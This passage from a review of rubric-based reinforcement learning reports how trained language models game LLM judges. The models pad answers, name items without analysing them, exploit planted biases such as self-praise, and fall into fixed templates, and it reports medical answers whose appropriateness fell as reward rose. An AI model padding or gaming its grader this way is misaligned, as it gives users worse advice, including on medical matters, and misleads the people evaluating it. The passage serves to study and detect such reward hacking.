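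*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on criteria that depend on one another. An answer should get less credit for its use of evidence if the facts behind it are wrong, but a plain sum gives full credit anyway. Each verdict can still be reasonable by itself. In the purchasing rubric, the next step depends on the recommendation. If the memo recommends an insolvent supplier, naming a buyer and a deadline makes the mistake more likely to happen, but the memo still earns a sixth of the reward for naming them.

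Under the weakest-link rule from decision analysis, a memo's score is its lowest rating, so high ratings elsewhere can't compensate for a low one. Only improving the weakest element raises the score. If a memo rates 20 for information and 90 for each of the other five requirements, improving its next step from 90 to 100 raises the average by 1.7 points but leaves the minimum at 20. Improving the information from 20 to 50 raises the average by 5 points and the minimum by 30.

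That rule is hard to train with, however. If verdicts are only yes or no, the minimum is 1 for a memo that meets everything and 0 for any other, so memos G and H would both score 0. A group of imperfect memos would then have identical rewards and give the algorithm nothing to compare. Similarly, when *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged each checklist into a single all-or-nothing item, about two thirds of the groups had identical rewards. Partial credit helps an agent that is still learning, which is a good reason for the sum's popularity.

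### Criteria that drop out of the comparison

Comparing answers within a group further disadvantages hard criteria, because a criterion that every answer misses has no effect on the comparison, whatever its weight. *RuACT* (2026) counted how often this happened while a small model, Qwen3-4B, trained on medical questions. No answer in the group met the criterion in 25.2 per cent of nearly 123,000 observations, and every answer met it in another 35.7 per cent.

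Suppose the purchasing agent notices signs of insolvency in one memo out of fifty. In a group of eight memos, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15 per cent. In the other 85 per cent of groups, no memo meets the criterion, so it has no effect on training. If half of all memos include a next step, more than 99 per cent of groups will contain some memos that include one and some that don't. Training can therefore reinforce the next step in almost every group, but the insolvency warning only occasionally.

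These criteria may be less difficult than they look. *RuACT* took 100 criteria that no answer had met and wrote each one into the prompt, which raised the share of answers that met it from 1.1 to 91.3 per cent. The model could usually meet a criterion but seldom did so unless the prompt stated it. Some of these answers may only mention the item without acting on it, since a model that has just read a criterion can repeat its words.

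### A test before any training

If the fixed rate is the problem, it should be visible in the reward before an agent has learned anything. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* checked this on the untrained Qwen3-4B's answers to 300 clinical cases. The researchers edited the answers in several ways and recorded how the reward changed, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Edit to the answer | Change in reward |
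|---|---|
| Name a concrete item without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Satisfy a criterion in part | +2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 |
| Add an unwarranted, high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 |

A paraphrase should not change the score, so differences of about a point are within the judge's noise. By that standard, deleting the most important advice in the answer barely lowered the score, and recommending a risky and needless test did not lower it. Naming an item was the only edit with a large effect. If the effects are additive, an answer that drops the key recommendation and names one more item gains about six points.

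Naming a general topic did not raise the average reward here, although in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, judges often made the error of crediting answers that matched a criterion's topic but not its claim. The results are compatible because the judges were different and an error can be common among false credits without raising the average reward. The test also can't show why naming an item raised the reward. Some criteria may have asked only for a mention, which would make the credit correct, and others may have asked for analysis that the judge failed to check.

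### Higher coverage, worse answers

The training runs confirmed the prediction. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* scored every medical model on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the share of points an answer earns on HealthBench under the detailed criteria for that conversation. Appropriateness is its score on a smaller set of criteria that physicians agreed on and the researchers kept out of training. These criteria measure whether the answer makes the right decision for the user, for instance whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

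Rubric training with the weighted sum raised Qwen3-4B's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. All three runs of the smaller model ended with appropriateness between 24 and 29. When the researchers repeated these runs and tested the model every 50 steps, more than half of the drop in appropriateness had occurred by step 50 of 300.

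The shortest prompts show the change most clearly. When one user writes only "My baby has a fever," the trained model replies with 10,890 characters and fails both of the physicians' criteria for this case. The first criterion requires the answer to recommend care with suitable urgency, without causing alarm or burying the referral in text. The second requires it either to ask for the missing facts that determine whether this is an emergency, such as the baby's age, or to explain what to do in each likely situation. Another answer by a trained model tells the user to call 911, but only after 2,165 characters.

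Answer length seems to explain little of the loss, since a variant with answers 42 per cent shorter was hardly more appropriate. The training data did not cause it either, because a model trained only to imitate sample answers from the same collection scored 66.3, above the untrained model. The best evidence against adding up the criteria is that grouping them, with their wording unchanged, so that they had to be met together recovered about a third of the loss. Compensation may account for some of the remaining two thirds, since the groups themselves were still added up, and so may whatever the criteria left out.

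Heavier weights did not help. The researchers tripled the weight of the critical criteria, removed the weight of those for formatting and duplicates, and turned those asking for needless tests into small penalties. Appropriateness ended at 25.3. The diagnosis could still be right. Making a critical item more valuable should weaken the incentive to trade it away, but extra weight can't help if no answer in the group meets the item, and a tripled weight may still be too small against about thirty criteria.

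All these scores come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is itself a language model. On HealthBench's own set of physician labels, its agreement with physicians was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. It did worst on complex responses, with 0.45 against the physicians' 0.57. Two other judges confirmed the direction of the change but not its size:

| Judge | Appropriateness before training | After training |
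|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 33.7 | 14.4 |
| Doubao-lite | 78.0 | 69.8 |

Doubao-lite, which belongs to the same family as the judge that supplied the training rewards, recorded by far the smallest loss. The share of physicians' criteria that it accepted and DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected rose from 27.5 per cent before training to about 45 per cent afterwards. Judge error therefore probably affected these runs along with the weighted sum, and the trained model had become especially good at satisfying judges like its own.

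### Why medicine fared worst and writing improved

The same paper trained separate models for medicine, science, dialogue and writing. The physicians' criteria only fit medicine, so for this comparison DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 200 answers per domain on four general questions. Does the answer deal with the main request first? Does it suit the user's situation? Does it leave out useless and repeated material? Does it separate well-supported claims from uncertain ones? The researchers also repeated part of the editing test in each domain:

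| Domain | Appropriateness before training | Change after training | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding unrequested substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

Medicine had the highest reward for naming an item and the largest decline. In science, naming an item earned no reward, because many criteria require actual work, such as deriving a threshold energy from a physical law. Of 300 science edits that named an item, 195 left the reward unchanged. Appropriateness still fell in science. The rubric rewarded correct material that nobody had asked for, so a model could increase its reward by elaborating.

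The decline in science is also of a different kind. The trained model did slightly better than before on the main request, but lost most of its points for useless or repeated material and some for ignoring the user's situation. It is debatable whether its answers are worse overall, because the judges disagreed when they compared whole answers without a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained science model in almost every decided pair, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained one in 90 per cent. In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained model.

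Writing is the real exception. Its rubric rewarded unrequested substance about as much as the dialogue rubric did, yet appropriateness rose by 16 points, and both judges preferred the trained model in nearly all decided pairs. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* leaves this unexplained. It suggests that writing models may work extra material into the text instead of adding it at the end, but in a follow-up test with matched amounts of material, its position made little difference. Checklist length does not explain the result either, since the medical and writing rubrics both have around thirty criteria per prompt. The reason may be that a story or an essay seldom depends on a single decision that extra detail could displace, but the experiments did not test this.

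## Padding answers and reasoning

In all four domains, the reward also rose when the researchers added correct but unrequested material. Such a reward encourages padding, which is text or reasoning that earns credit or looks thorough but does not improve the decision.

A purchasing memo could contain three kinds of padding. Extra claims are further statements about the subject, such as a paragraph on the history of supplier X's factory. Ornament, such as stock disclaimers, surplus headings and remarks on how careful the analysis is, carries no information about the suppliers. Padded reasoning is steps that the agent takes or displays only because the judge grades them, such as opening the same delivery record three times. Extra claims can be false, ornament makes the useful parts harder to find, and needless steps waste time and money.

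### More complete, less accurate

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how extra claims affect an answer. They took the medical model trained with the strong judge, which made comparatively few errors, and had the three reference judges compare its answers with the starting model's on 500 prompts. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4 per cent when they didn't. A majority of the judges picked a winner both times on 432 prompts, and on 304 of those the majority chose the trained model with the rubric and the starting model without it.

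The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Starting model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Over the same training run, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Accuracy seems to have fallen mostly because answers made more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues followed individual prompts through training and found that as answers met more of the criteria that reward content, they contained more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were false did not change with them (−0.01). An agent can therefore make more mistakes without becoming less reliable on each point.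 If 5 per cent of its claims are false, independently of one another, the chance of at least one false claim is 40 per cent in a memo with 10 claims and 79 per cent in a memo with 30.

The rating scale magnifies this. Answers scored 7 if they had no detectable errors and 1 if they had five or more, so a longer answer loses points even if its claims are just as reliable. The judges also had instructions to score a long list with several mistakes below a short, accurate answer. The rule is sensible for medical advice, but part of the preference for the starting model came from it.

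The other runs show the same pattern. When GPT-5.4 alone compared the models, training with the weak judge had lowered overall quality by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science. With the strong judge, the losses were 0.95 and 0.31, so better judging prevents much of the loss but not all of it.

On HealthBench conversations the decline was much smaller, at 0.24 points overall, and a majority of the judges preferred the starting model on 407 of 718 prompts with a clear result. Mahmoud and colleagues connect this with HealthBench's rubrics, which put 22.5 per cent of their weight on faults, but the rubrics can't explain the ratings, because the model never trained on them and the judges who gave the ratings did not see them. A simpler explanation is that the answers grew less on these prompts, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters.

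### Why faults are harder to list than contents

Most of the weight in the training rubrics went to criteria that rewarded including something rather than avoiding faults. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of fault-avoidance criteria they met slipped from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Criteria for disclaimers rose the most of any category, from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent. Criteria for specific factual statements, which carry almost half the weight and require actual knowledge, rose only from 21.1 to 33.7 per cent.

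A rubric's author can list what an answer should contain before the agent writes anything, because a reference answer or a textbook already contains it. Faults are harder to list because they depend on what the agent writes. An agent writing a purchasing memo might invent a quote, misread a date, use last year's prices, bury the warning about supplier X on the second page, or go wrong in a way nobody has thought of. The rubric needs either a separate criterion for each fault or a general one, such as "contains no errors", that leaves the judge to find the faults without guidance.

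Faults are also harder to check for than required items. A judge can confirm that a memo names a next step by finding one sentence, but confirming that it contains no false figure means comparing every figure with the file, and each added claim makes the job longer.

Judges may not notice that an answer is too long, even when a criterion covers length. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested Gemini-3-Flash on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with known labels for length. The model recognised 70 per cent of the answers that were too short but only 14 per cent of those that were too long. Adding "the memo is not padded" to the rubric would do very little to prevent padding with a judge like that.

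### A bias planted in the judge

Ornament is harder to study than extra claims, because real judges have many biases at once and nobody can observe true quality directly. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by planting a bias of their own. Their training environment, CHERRL, has two judges. One scores the answer against the rubric as usual, and the other looks for a single feature:

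Reward = rubric score + 0.5 × b

Here b is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The software records the two parts separately, so the researchers can see when the total keeps rising while the rubric score stalls or falls.

They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. In separate runs on each, they planted a preference for particular words, for blessing phrases, for self-praise or for a set format. They dated the onset of exploitation to the first training step at which two measures had both passed a threshold: the gap between the total reward and the rubric score, and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature. Since the date depends on the thresholds, they tried 12 pairs and took the most frequent result. Exploitation appeared in six of the eight settings:

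| Planted preference | Tasks | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Test score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Set format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |

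The odds ratio measures how strongly a feature was associated with successful answers in the first 60 steps, before any exploitation began. It is the odds that a successful answer has the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one has it. A value below 1 means the feature was more common in unsuccessful answers.

A model learns to exploit a bias more easily when the rewarded feature already tends to appear in good answers. Training reinforces whole answers, so a blessing at the end of a good answer spreads along with the good parts. Self-praise was more common in weak answers, so its bonus first had to make up for their lower rubric scores. Within each set of tasks, the features caught on in exactly the order of their odds ratios. With only three features per set, though, random orderings would match this well in both sets one time in 36. The odds ratio also doesn't determine the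 onset by itself, since particular words on VerInstruct had the highest ratio of all but took longer to catch on than blessings on HealthBench.

The habit then spreads faster if the model can reliably produce the feature when asked. When the researchers asked the untrained model for each feature, it succeeded every time with the particular words, 98.7 per cent of the time with blessings and 95 per cent with self-praise, but only 66 per cent with the set format. The format also spread most slowly. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 0.5 or 1 didn't help, and the format still took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 per cent of answers.

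The two settings without exploitation were blessing phrases on VerInstruct and the set format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare in those tasks for the model to find them, and that longer training might have changed the result. That would fit how GRPO works, since it can only reinforce what some answer already contains, but the experiments did not test this explanation.

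Self-praise did the most damage. Training with this bias lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without any planted bias raised it to 47.4. Models trained with the other two biases still improved a little on HealthBench, but less than the cleanly trained model. On the instruction-following test, the cleanly trained model rose from 31.7 to 33.3, while all three biased models fell below 31.7, and the self-praising model again scored lowest. Self-praise may do more harm because it tends to appear in weak answers, so reinforcing it also reinforces their other weaknesses.

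Some of this would not have shown up on a general test. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers in pairs, the self-praising VerInstruct model scored 10.5, and the cleanly trained one scored 8.5. The researchers suspect that the judge rates answers higher for some of the same features.

The habit is also hard to spot in a single answer, which may look fluent. Monitors that examined each training step in isolation missed three of the six cases. The researchers' detection agent compared early answers with late ones and found all six. Its best version dated them with an average error of 20 steps.

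Because the researchers planted the biases, CHERRL can't show how common such biases are in real judges. The bonus was also large, given that a rubric score above 0.5 counted as success. CHERRL does show that an agent can pick up a purely decorative habit in fewer than 100 steps, and that a run can look normal for more than 400 steps before such a habit takes hold.

### Steps shown because a judge grades them

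An agent that searches the web produces a long record of thoughts, queries and results before it answers. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the agent gains nothing by making this record look impressive. If a judge also grades the record, extra checking can raise the reward, because the judge can easily mistake a larger number of checks for better checking.

In *ARBOR*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a good reason to grade the steps anyway. They trained agents on questions that require facts from several documents. In the run with an 8-billion-parameter model, rewards based only on final answers would have been identical within 40.7 per cent of the groups, and the algorithm learns nothing from such groups. They therefore added a small reward for the search itself. A judge compares two records at a time under a general criterion, such as how precisely the agent words its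 queries, and the result has a weight of 0.1 in the total reward.

In their instructions for writing criteria, Liu and colleagues require a low score, rather than credit for thoroughness, for an agent that keeps searching, doubting or delaying once the evidence is sufficient. They also require a low score for stopping too early. This matters because penalizing only excess searching would teach the agent to guess. One of the most frequently used criteria, which scored 84 groups of answers, was about stopping when the evidence is sufficient. Liu and colleagues also accepted a criterion only if its scores did not conflict with the correctness of the answers, and they capped each attempt at ten searches.

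The 8-billion-parameter agent's average accuracy rose to 61.1 per cent, compared with 56.9 per cent for the same model trained only on final answers, so grading an agent's steps is compatible with better answers. Liu and colleagues do not report the number of searches or the length of the records, so their results do not show whether the rule against needless searching worked.

They also tried something closer to a fixed rubric, in which a language model wrote criteria for each question from the question and its correct answer, without seeing any searches. The judge then rated the entire record against those criteria. Compared with final-answer rewards, accuracy was 1.3 points higher for the smallest model, the same for the middle one and 4.1 points lower for the largest. Padding could explain the largest model's drop, but so could criteria that described the wrong things.

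### Missing penalties or the weighted sum?

Researchers disagree about why rubric training makes answers longer and worse. Mahmoud and colleagues blame rubrics that leave out penalties. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* starts from their result but blames the weighted sum. A short formula shows where the two accounts differ. Suppose an agent adds a passage that has probability p of meeting one more criterion, with weight w, and probability q of committing a fault that costs f points. If W is the total positive weight, then:

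Change in expected reward = (p × w − q × f) ÷ W

If the rubric doesn't mention the fault, f is zero and the passage can't lower the reward, however useless it is. The obvious remedy is to add penalties. The objection is that the sum includes w for the passage even when the answer gets the main decision wrong, and that an agent can offset a penalty by adding more padding. Suppose the purchasing rubric subtracted one point for burying the recommendation. A memo that buried it under text meeting two more criteria would still gain a point overall.

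*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* first tested whether length itself causes the harm by repeating the medical training with the response limit halved, from 8,192 to 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words). Answers were 42 per cent shorter, but appropriateness was 27.1, hardly different from the 26.0 of the ordinary run. Coverage fell slightly, to 30.4.

This result shows that not every cut helps, but it is less informative about padding. The ordinary run's answers were about four times as long as the untrained model's, so the shortened ones were probably still more than twice as long. A length limit also doesn't teach an agent what to leave out, so a shorter memo can still cover the factory's history and omit the unpaid bills.

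Changing how the verdicts are combined provides better evidence. When the judge read the same checklist as a whole and gave one overall score, appropriateness ended at 36.7, recovering nearly 40 per cent of the loss. These are controlled experiments, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues describe their own evidence as correlational. Adding up the verdicts is therefore very likely one of the causes in medicine.

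This is probably not the only cause, because most of the loss remained and some of the paper's other results fit the theory of missing penalties. Recommending a needless, risky test did not lower an answer's score, because no criterion forbade it. The researchers then grouped the criteria and added a sentence to each group naming a fault that would void the group. Under that reward, the same test lowered the score by 5.8 points. But after training, removing these sentences lowered appropriateness by only 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs. In science, recombining the criteria without rewriting them recovered at most 3.2 points. Rewriting them into groups with fault sentences recovered 7.5 points, although the rewriting changed more than the penalties.

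The grouped rubric did not stop padding either. It still adds up scores from a few groups, so an answer can gain points by including material that completes another group. The trained model's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model.

Neither paper ran the direct test, which would be to train on a plain weighted sum with a large share of the weight on faults. The reweighted medical run did no better than the ordinary one, but the researchers had turned only 2.6 per cent of its criteria into penalties.

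### A run in which answers got shorter

Training a model on a summed checklist does not always lead to padding. Rao and Callison-Burch trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 320 prompts with complex instructions. Each prompt had around seven yes-or-no criteria written by experts, and the reward was the usual weighted sum. They tested the model every five steps on another 81 prompts. At the best checkpoint, step 25 of 50, the average score had risen from 0.756 to 0.795 and the number of perfect answers from 21 to 30, while the average length had fallen by 33 per cent, from 1,097 to 733 tokens. On IFEval, a separate test of following instructions, the model did as well as before or better on eight of nine types of instruction.

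Each part of this result is fragile. The researchers chose the checkpoint using the same 81 prompts on which they report results, and the training scores declined later in the run. A second judge, scoring fresh answers, found a smaller gain of 0.023 that could be due to chance. The IFEval gains were not statistically significant, and answer length showed no trend across the 50 training batches, so the short answers at step 25 may be partly due to chance. Still, if the model had been learning to pad, its answers should not have been a third shorter at its best checkpoint.

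The type of criterion may explain the difference. The largest gains were in style, phrasing and format, and an agent can't meet a requirement such as "use exactly three sentences" by writing more. The short run is a less convincing explanation, because more than half of the medical model's drop in appropriateness had occurred by step 50.

### Adjusting scores for length

Evaluations of leading models now take length into account. HealthBench Professional, a 2026 test based on clinicians' real chats with AI models, adjusts its scores for response length. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), which compares AI systems on several medical tests, the adjustment applies to each of a model's 4,200 grades before averaging. Only the final average is limited to the reporting range, so a long answer that earns few points can have a negative score.

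Scores that aren't adjusted for length are harder to interpret. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model from the Korean company Naver that learned to answer clinical questions partly through rubric rewards. When the model answered without a separate reasoning stage, training raised its score on HealthBench Hard, a difficult version of HealthBench, from 22.95 to 41.87, the highest among the models compared. The comparison did not adjust for length, so we can't tell from it whether longer answers account for part of the gain.

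Adjusting for length is a crude remedy because it penalizes a thorough answer as much as a padded one of the same length. It makes padding less effective at raising scores on the scoreboard, but developers who train with the same penalty should expect shorter answers, not necessarily better decisions, as the medical run with the halved limit showed.

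## Forcing cases into familiar templates

Rubric training can make an agent's answers alike, so that it treats each new case as an example of a type it already knows, despite evidence to the contrary. This is template forcing, and it can affect the form or content of an answer.

A template of form is a fixed layout. The purchasing agent might write every memo under six headings, one for each criterion, always listing postponement as the third alternative and ending by telling the buyer to act by Friday. It would use the same layout for a box of screws as for a contract on which the whole factory depends. A template of content is a fixed reading of the case. Suppose most of the training files involve a choice between a cheap but unreliable supplier and an expensive but reliable one. The agent then receives a file in which the cheaper supplier also delivers more punctually, and it still advises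 the company to pay more for reliability.

A fixed layout is often harmless, and managers who read dozens of memos may prefer one. But it distorts the content when the agent has nothing to put under a heading and invents something. Templates of form and templates of content can also occur separately, since an agent can misread a file in a memo without headings and can spot an insolvency in a memo with six standard ones. Reviewers can find a template of form by comparing answers to different prompts, but to find a template of content they have to change a decisive fact and check whether the decision changes.

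### One layout that pays on every prompt

*Rubric Dropout* attributes fixed layouts to generic criteria, such as "uses clear language" and "well-organized", which recur in the rubrics of many prompts. A model that opens every answer with a bulleted summary can satisfy "well-organized" whatever the question was, and training then reinforces the summary on all those prompts at once. If a training step covers 64 prompts and 40 of their rubrics include a criterion for good organisation, the summary can earn credit on 40 prompts, whereas knowing the right dose of a particular drug may earn credit on only one. The purchasing rubric is an extreme case because all six of its criteria apply to every file.

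Prompt-specific criteria can also require a particular layout. In one science prompt in the training data, the task is to find the probability that a die shows a number that is neither odd nor a multiple of 5. The answer is one half, since only 2, 4 and 6 qualify, but one of the rubric's 16 criteria requires at least four numbered sections with descriptive headings. Another rubric, for a question about the age at which children typically suffer a certain elbow injury, requires both a brief, direct statement and a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors.

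The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science prompts with such rubrics, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the models on prompts from outside the training set, using HealthBench-Hard for the medical models and ResearchQA, a set of research questions, for the science models. Both GPT-4o-mini and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored these answers. The reference judge costs about 20 times as much, so it is too expensive to grade every training answer.

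On HealthBench-Hard, both judges' scores for the largest model rose at first. The reference judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score went on climbing to 72 per cent. On ResearchQA, the reference judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak by step 600. The smaller models also declined:

| Model size | HealthBench-Hard, peak | HealthBench-Hard, average of steps 400–600 | ResearchQA, peak | ResearchQA, average of steps 400–600 |
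|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |

Each row comes from a single training run per subject, but the decline appears in all six. A stricter reference judge would lower the whole curve by the same amount, so strictness alone could not make it turn downwards. A bias that grew as the answers changed could cause the downturn, which is a reason to look at the answers as well.

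Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which met the criteria for structure but added little. On the science prompts, every answer from this stage also hit the length limit, so it is hard to tell how much of the 22-point fall comes from the template, how much from padding, and how much from answers being cut off.

The largest medical model did worst on context awareness, or whether an answer takes account of the user's particular situation. At step 600, the reference judge accepted 31.3 per cent of these criteria, compared with 50.2 per cent of all clinical criteria. A model that gave everyone the same layout and advice would show this weakness, but these criteria may simply be hard. Without the starting model's score on them, the result doesn't show that training made things worse. A run that left out a random half of the criteria at each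 step reached 44.0 per cent, which suggests that the fixed rubric contributed. With the 4-billion-parameter model, though, the same change made almost no difference (34.0 and 34.5 per cent).

### Different words, same answer

Researchers often track variety with entropy, which measures how unpredictable a model's next word is. Between steps 300 and 600 of *Rubric Dropout*'s science runs with the largest model, entropy averaged 0.295 with the full rubric and 0.347 with the random omissions. The difference in the medical runs was in the same direction but smaller.

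Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, also saw entropy fall when they trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction with a fixed rubric. The training reward climbed almost to its maximum, but with GPT-5.2 as judge, the trained model's win rate against the starting model, averaged over five runs, levelled off between 55 and 65 per cent. The less varied stories were still better than the starting model's more often than not, so a model can lose variety and stop improving without its answers getting worse.

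Entropy can also miss a template altogether. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, split the variety of an agent's reasoning into two parts:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

Here X is the prompt and Z is the reasoning. H(Z) is the total variety of the reasoning, and H(Z | X) is its variety when the model answers the same prompt repeatedly. The mutual information, I(X; Z), measures how much the reasoning reveals about which prompt it belongs to. Eight memos on one supplier file could differ in wording, making H(Z | X) high, but still fit any other file if someone changed the names. I(X; Z) would then be close to zero. Wang and colleagues call this template collapse.

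Researchers test for collapse by calculating which prompt in a batch makes a given piece of reasoning most probable. If collapse is complete, this method does no better than chance, picking the right prompt from a batch of 64 only one time in 64. Across their training runs, one measure of mutual information correlated with final performance at +0.39, while entropy correlated at between −0.11 and −0.14. The agents worked on tasks such as planning, mathematics and web navigation without rubric rewards, so the results do not show how often rubric training causes collapse. But they do make entropy weak evidence about whether answers to different prompts are alike. The repeated headings and placeholder lists are more direct evidence.

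### The Einstellung effect

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins described the Einstellung effect, in which people who have solved a series of puzzles with one method tend to keep using it on later puzzles that have a simpler solution. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests language models for the same habit in medical diagnosis.

They began with 226,814 cases covering 49 diseases and kept those in which the correct disease and its closest rival were almost equally probable. A language model rewrote each case as a patient's own account, then made a second version, replacing only the facts that pointed to the correct disease with facts that pointed to the rival. The test included only the 5,383 pairs for which at least two of three leading models agreed that the altered case indicated the rival. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of these pairs and judged 96.1 per cent of those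 valid.

In one pair of cases, a 22-year-old smoker with a family history of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, has sudden, stabbing chest pain and is short of breath. In the original case, he has had a pneumothorax before, and the correct diagnosis is another one. In the altered case, he has instead had a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg, and the correct diagnosis is a pulmonary embolism, in which a clot blocks an artery in the lung. The model diagnosed a pneumothorax both times.

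The trap rate measures how often this happens:

Trap rate = (pairs in which the model diagnoses the original correctly and repeats that diagnosis for the altered case) ÷ (pairs in which it diagnoses the original correctly)

| Model | Originals correct (%) | Trap rate (%) | Both cases correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3 | 51.9 | 15.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6 | 60.9 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1 | 43.0 | 12.4 |
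| Kimi K2 | 47.8 | 47.1 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3 | 43.5 | 11.9 |
| Baichuan-M2 | 45.0 | 66.1 | 7.2 |
| Lingshu-7B | 14.9 | 36.7 | 3.2 |

When GPT-5 had diagnosed the original case correctly, it repeated that diagnosis for the altered case 51.9 per cent of the time, found the new diagnosis about 29 per cent of the time, and gave a third answer in the remaining 19 per cent. A model with a low trap rate can still be poor at diagnosis. Lingshu-7B, a small medical model, has the lowest rate in the table but diagnosed only one in seven of the original cases correctly.

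The rates may somewhat overstate stubbornness, because the cases are ambiguous by design. A young smoker with a family history of collapsed lungs could have a collapsed lung even if he once had a clot. A doctor would order a scan, but the test accepts only one answer. Still, a great many cases would have to be disputable to explain a rate of over 50 per cent, and the physicians rejected few of the cases they checked.

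### Facts noticed and then overruled

Chen and colleagues divided the errors into three kinds, using GPT-5 to classify them and human experts to check a sample. In "blindness", the model's reasoning omits the decisive fact. In "underthinking", the reasoning includes the fact but settles on the familiar diagnosis without working out what the fact implies. In "overthinking", it explains away the contrary evidence, for instance by inventing a mechanism that makes the fact fit. For GPT-5, the figures were just over 35, 43 and 22 per cent, apparently as shares of all its errors, since they add up to about 100.

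A purchasing agent could make the same mistakes with supplier X. It might leave the unpaid bills out of the memo, or list them and recommend X anyway. It might also argue that X's demand for payment in advance is a sign of strength, because only a supplier with a full order book can insist on it. This last memo would be the most dangerous, because a manager might be reassured to see that the agent had considered the warning.

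Models often notice a relevant fact but fail to use it. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, tested 28 models on rules about when a drug is unsafe. Some questions changed a patient detail so that a warning no longer applied. Models mentioned the changed detail in 85.6 per cent of their wrong answers to these questions, but chose the same drugs as before in 69.8 per cent of them.

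One question concerned a rule that older patients should take less of the painkiller tramadol if their kidney function is below 30 millilitres per minute. The patient's value was 52. Lingshu-32B's reasoning cited this figure and included the conclusion that no listed drug needed a lower dose. It then returned to general concerns about tramadol and weak kidneys, and the model gave tramadol as its final answer.

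The models were better at applying warnings than at withdrawing them. They answered 57.7 per cent of questions correctly when the change made a warning apply, but only 37.1 per cent when it removed one. This suggests that some apparent template-following is a general preference for caution. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model, had no such imbalance (74.6 and 77.9 per cent), but it answered both questions correctly in only 48.3 per cent of the linked pairs.

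### Newer models and altered riddles

*MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on newer models, using 217 pairs of maternal and child health cases that clinicians wrote. The trap rate was 25.6 per cent for GPT-5.4, 25.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50.4 per cent for GLM-5.

These figures aren't directly comparable with those from *MedEinst*, because Adewuyi and colleagues count any wrong answer on the altered case, even if it doesn't repeat the original diagnosis. By that method, GPT-5's rate on the older test would be about 71 per cent instead of 51.9, so the newer models did much better under a stricter count. Easier cases may explain part of the improvement, since GPT-5.4 diagnosed 77.4 per cent of the originals correctly. Chen and colleagues had suggested that more capable models stick more firmly to what is statistically likely. The *MamaBench* results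 are evidence against this as a general rule, because the two models with the lowest trap rates also had the highest accuracy on the originals.

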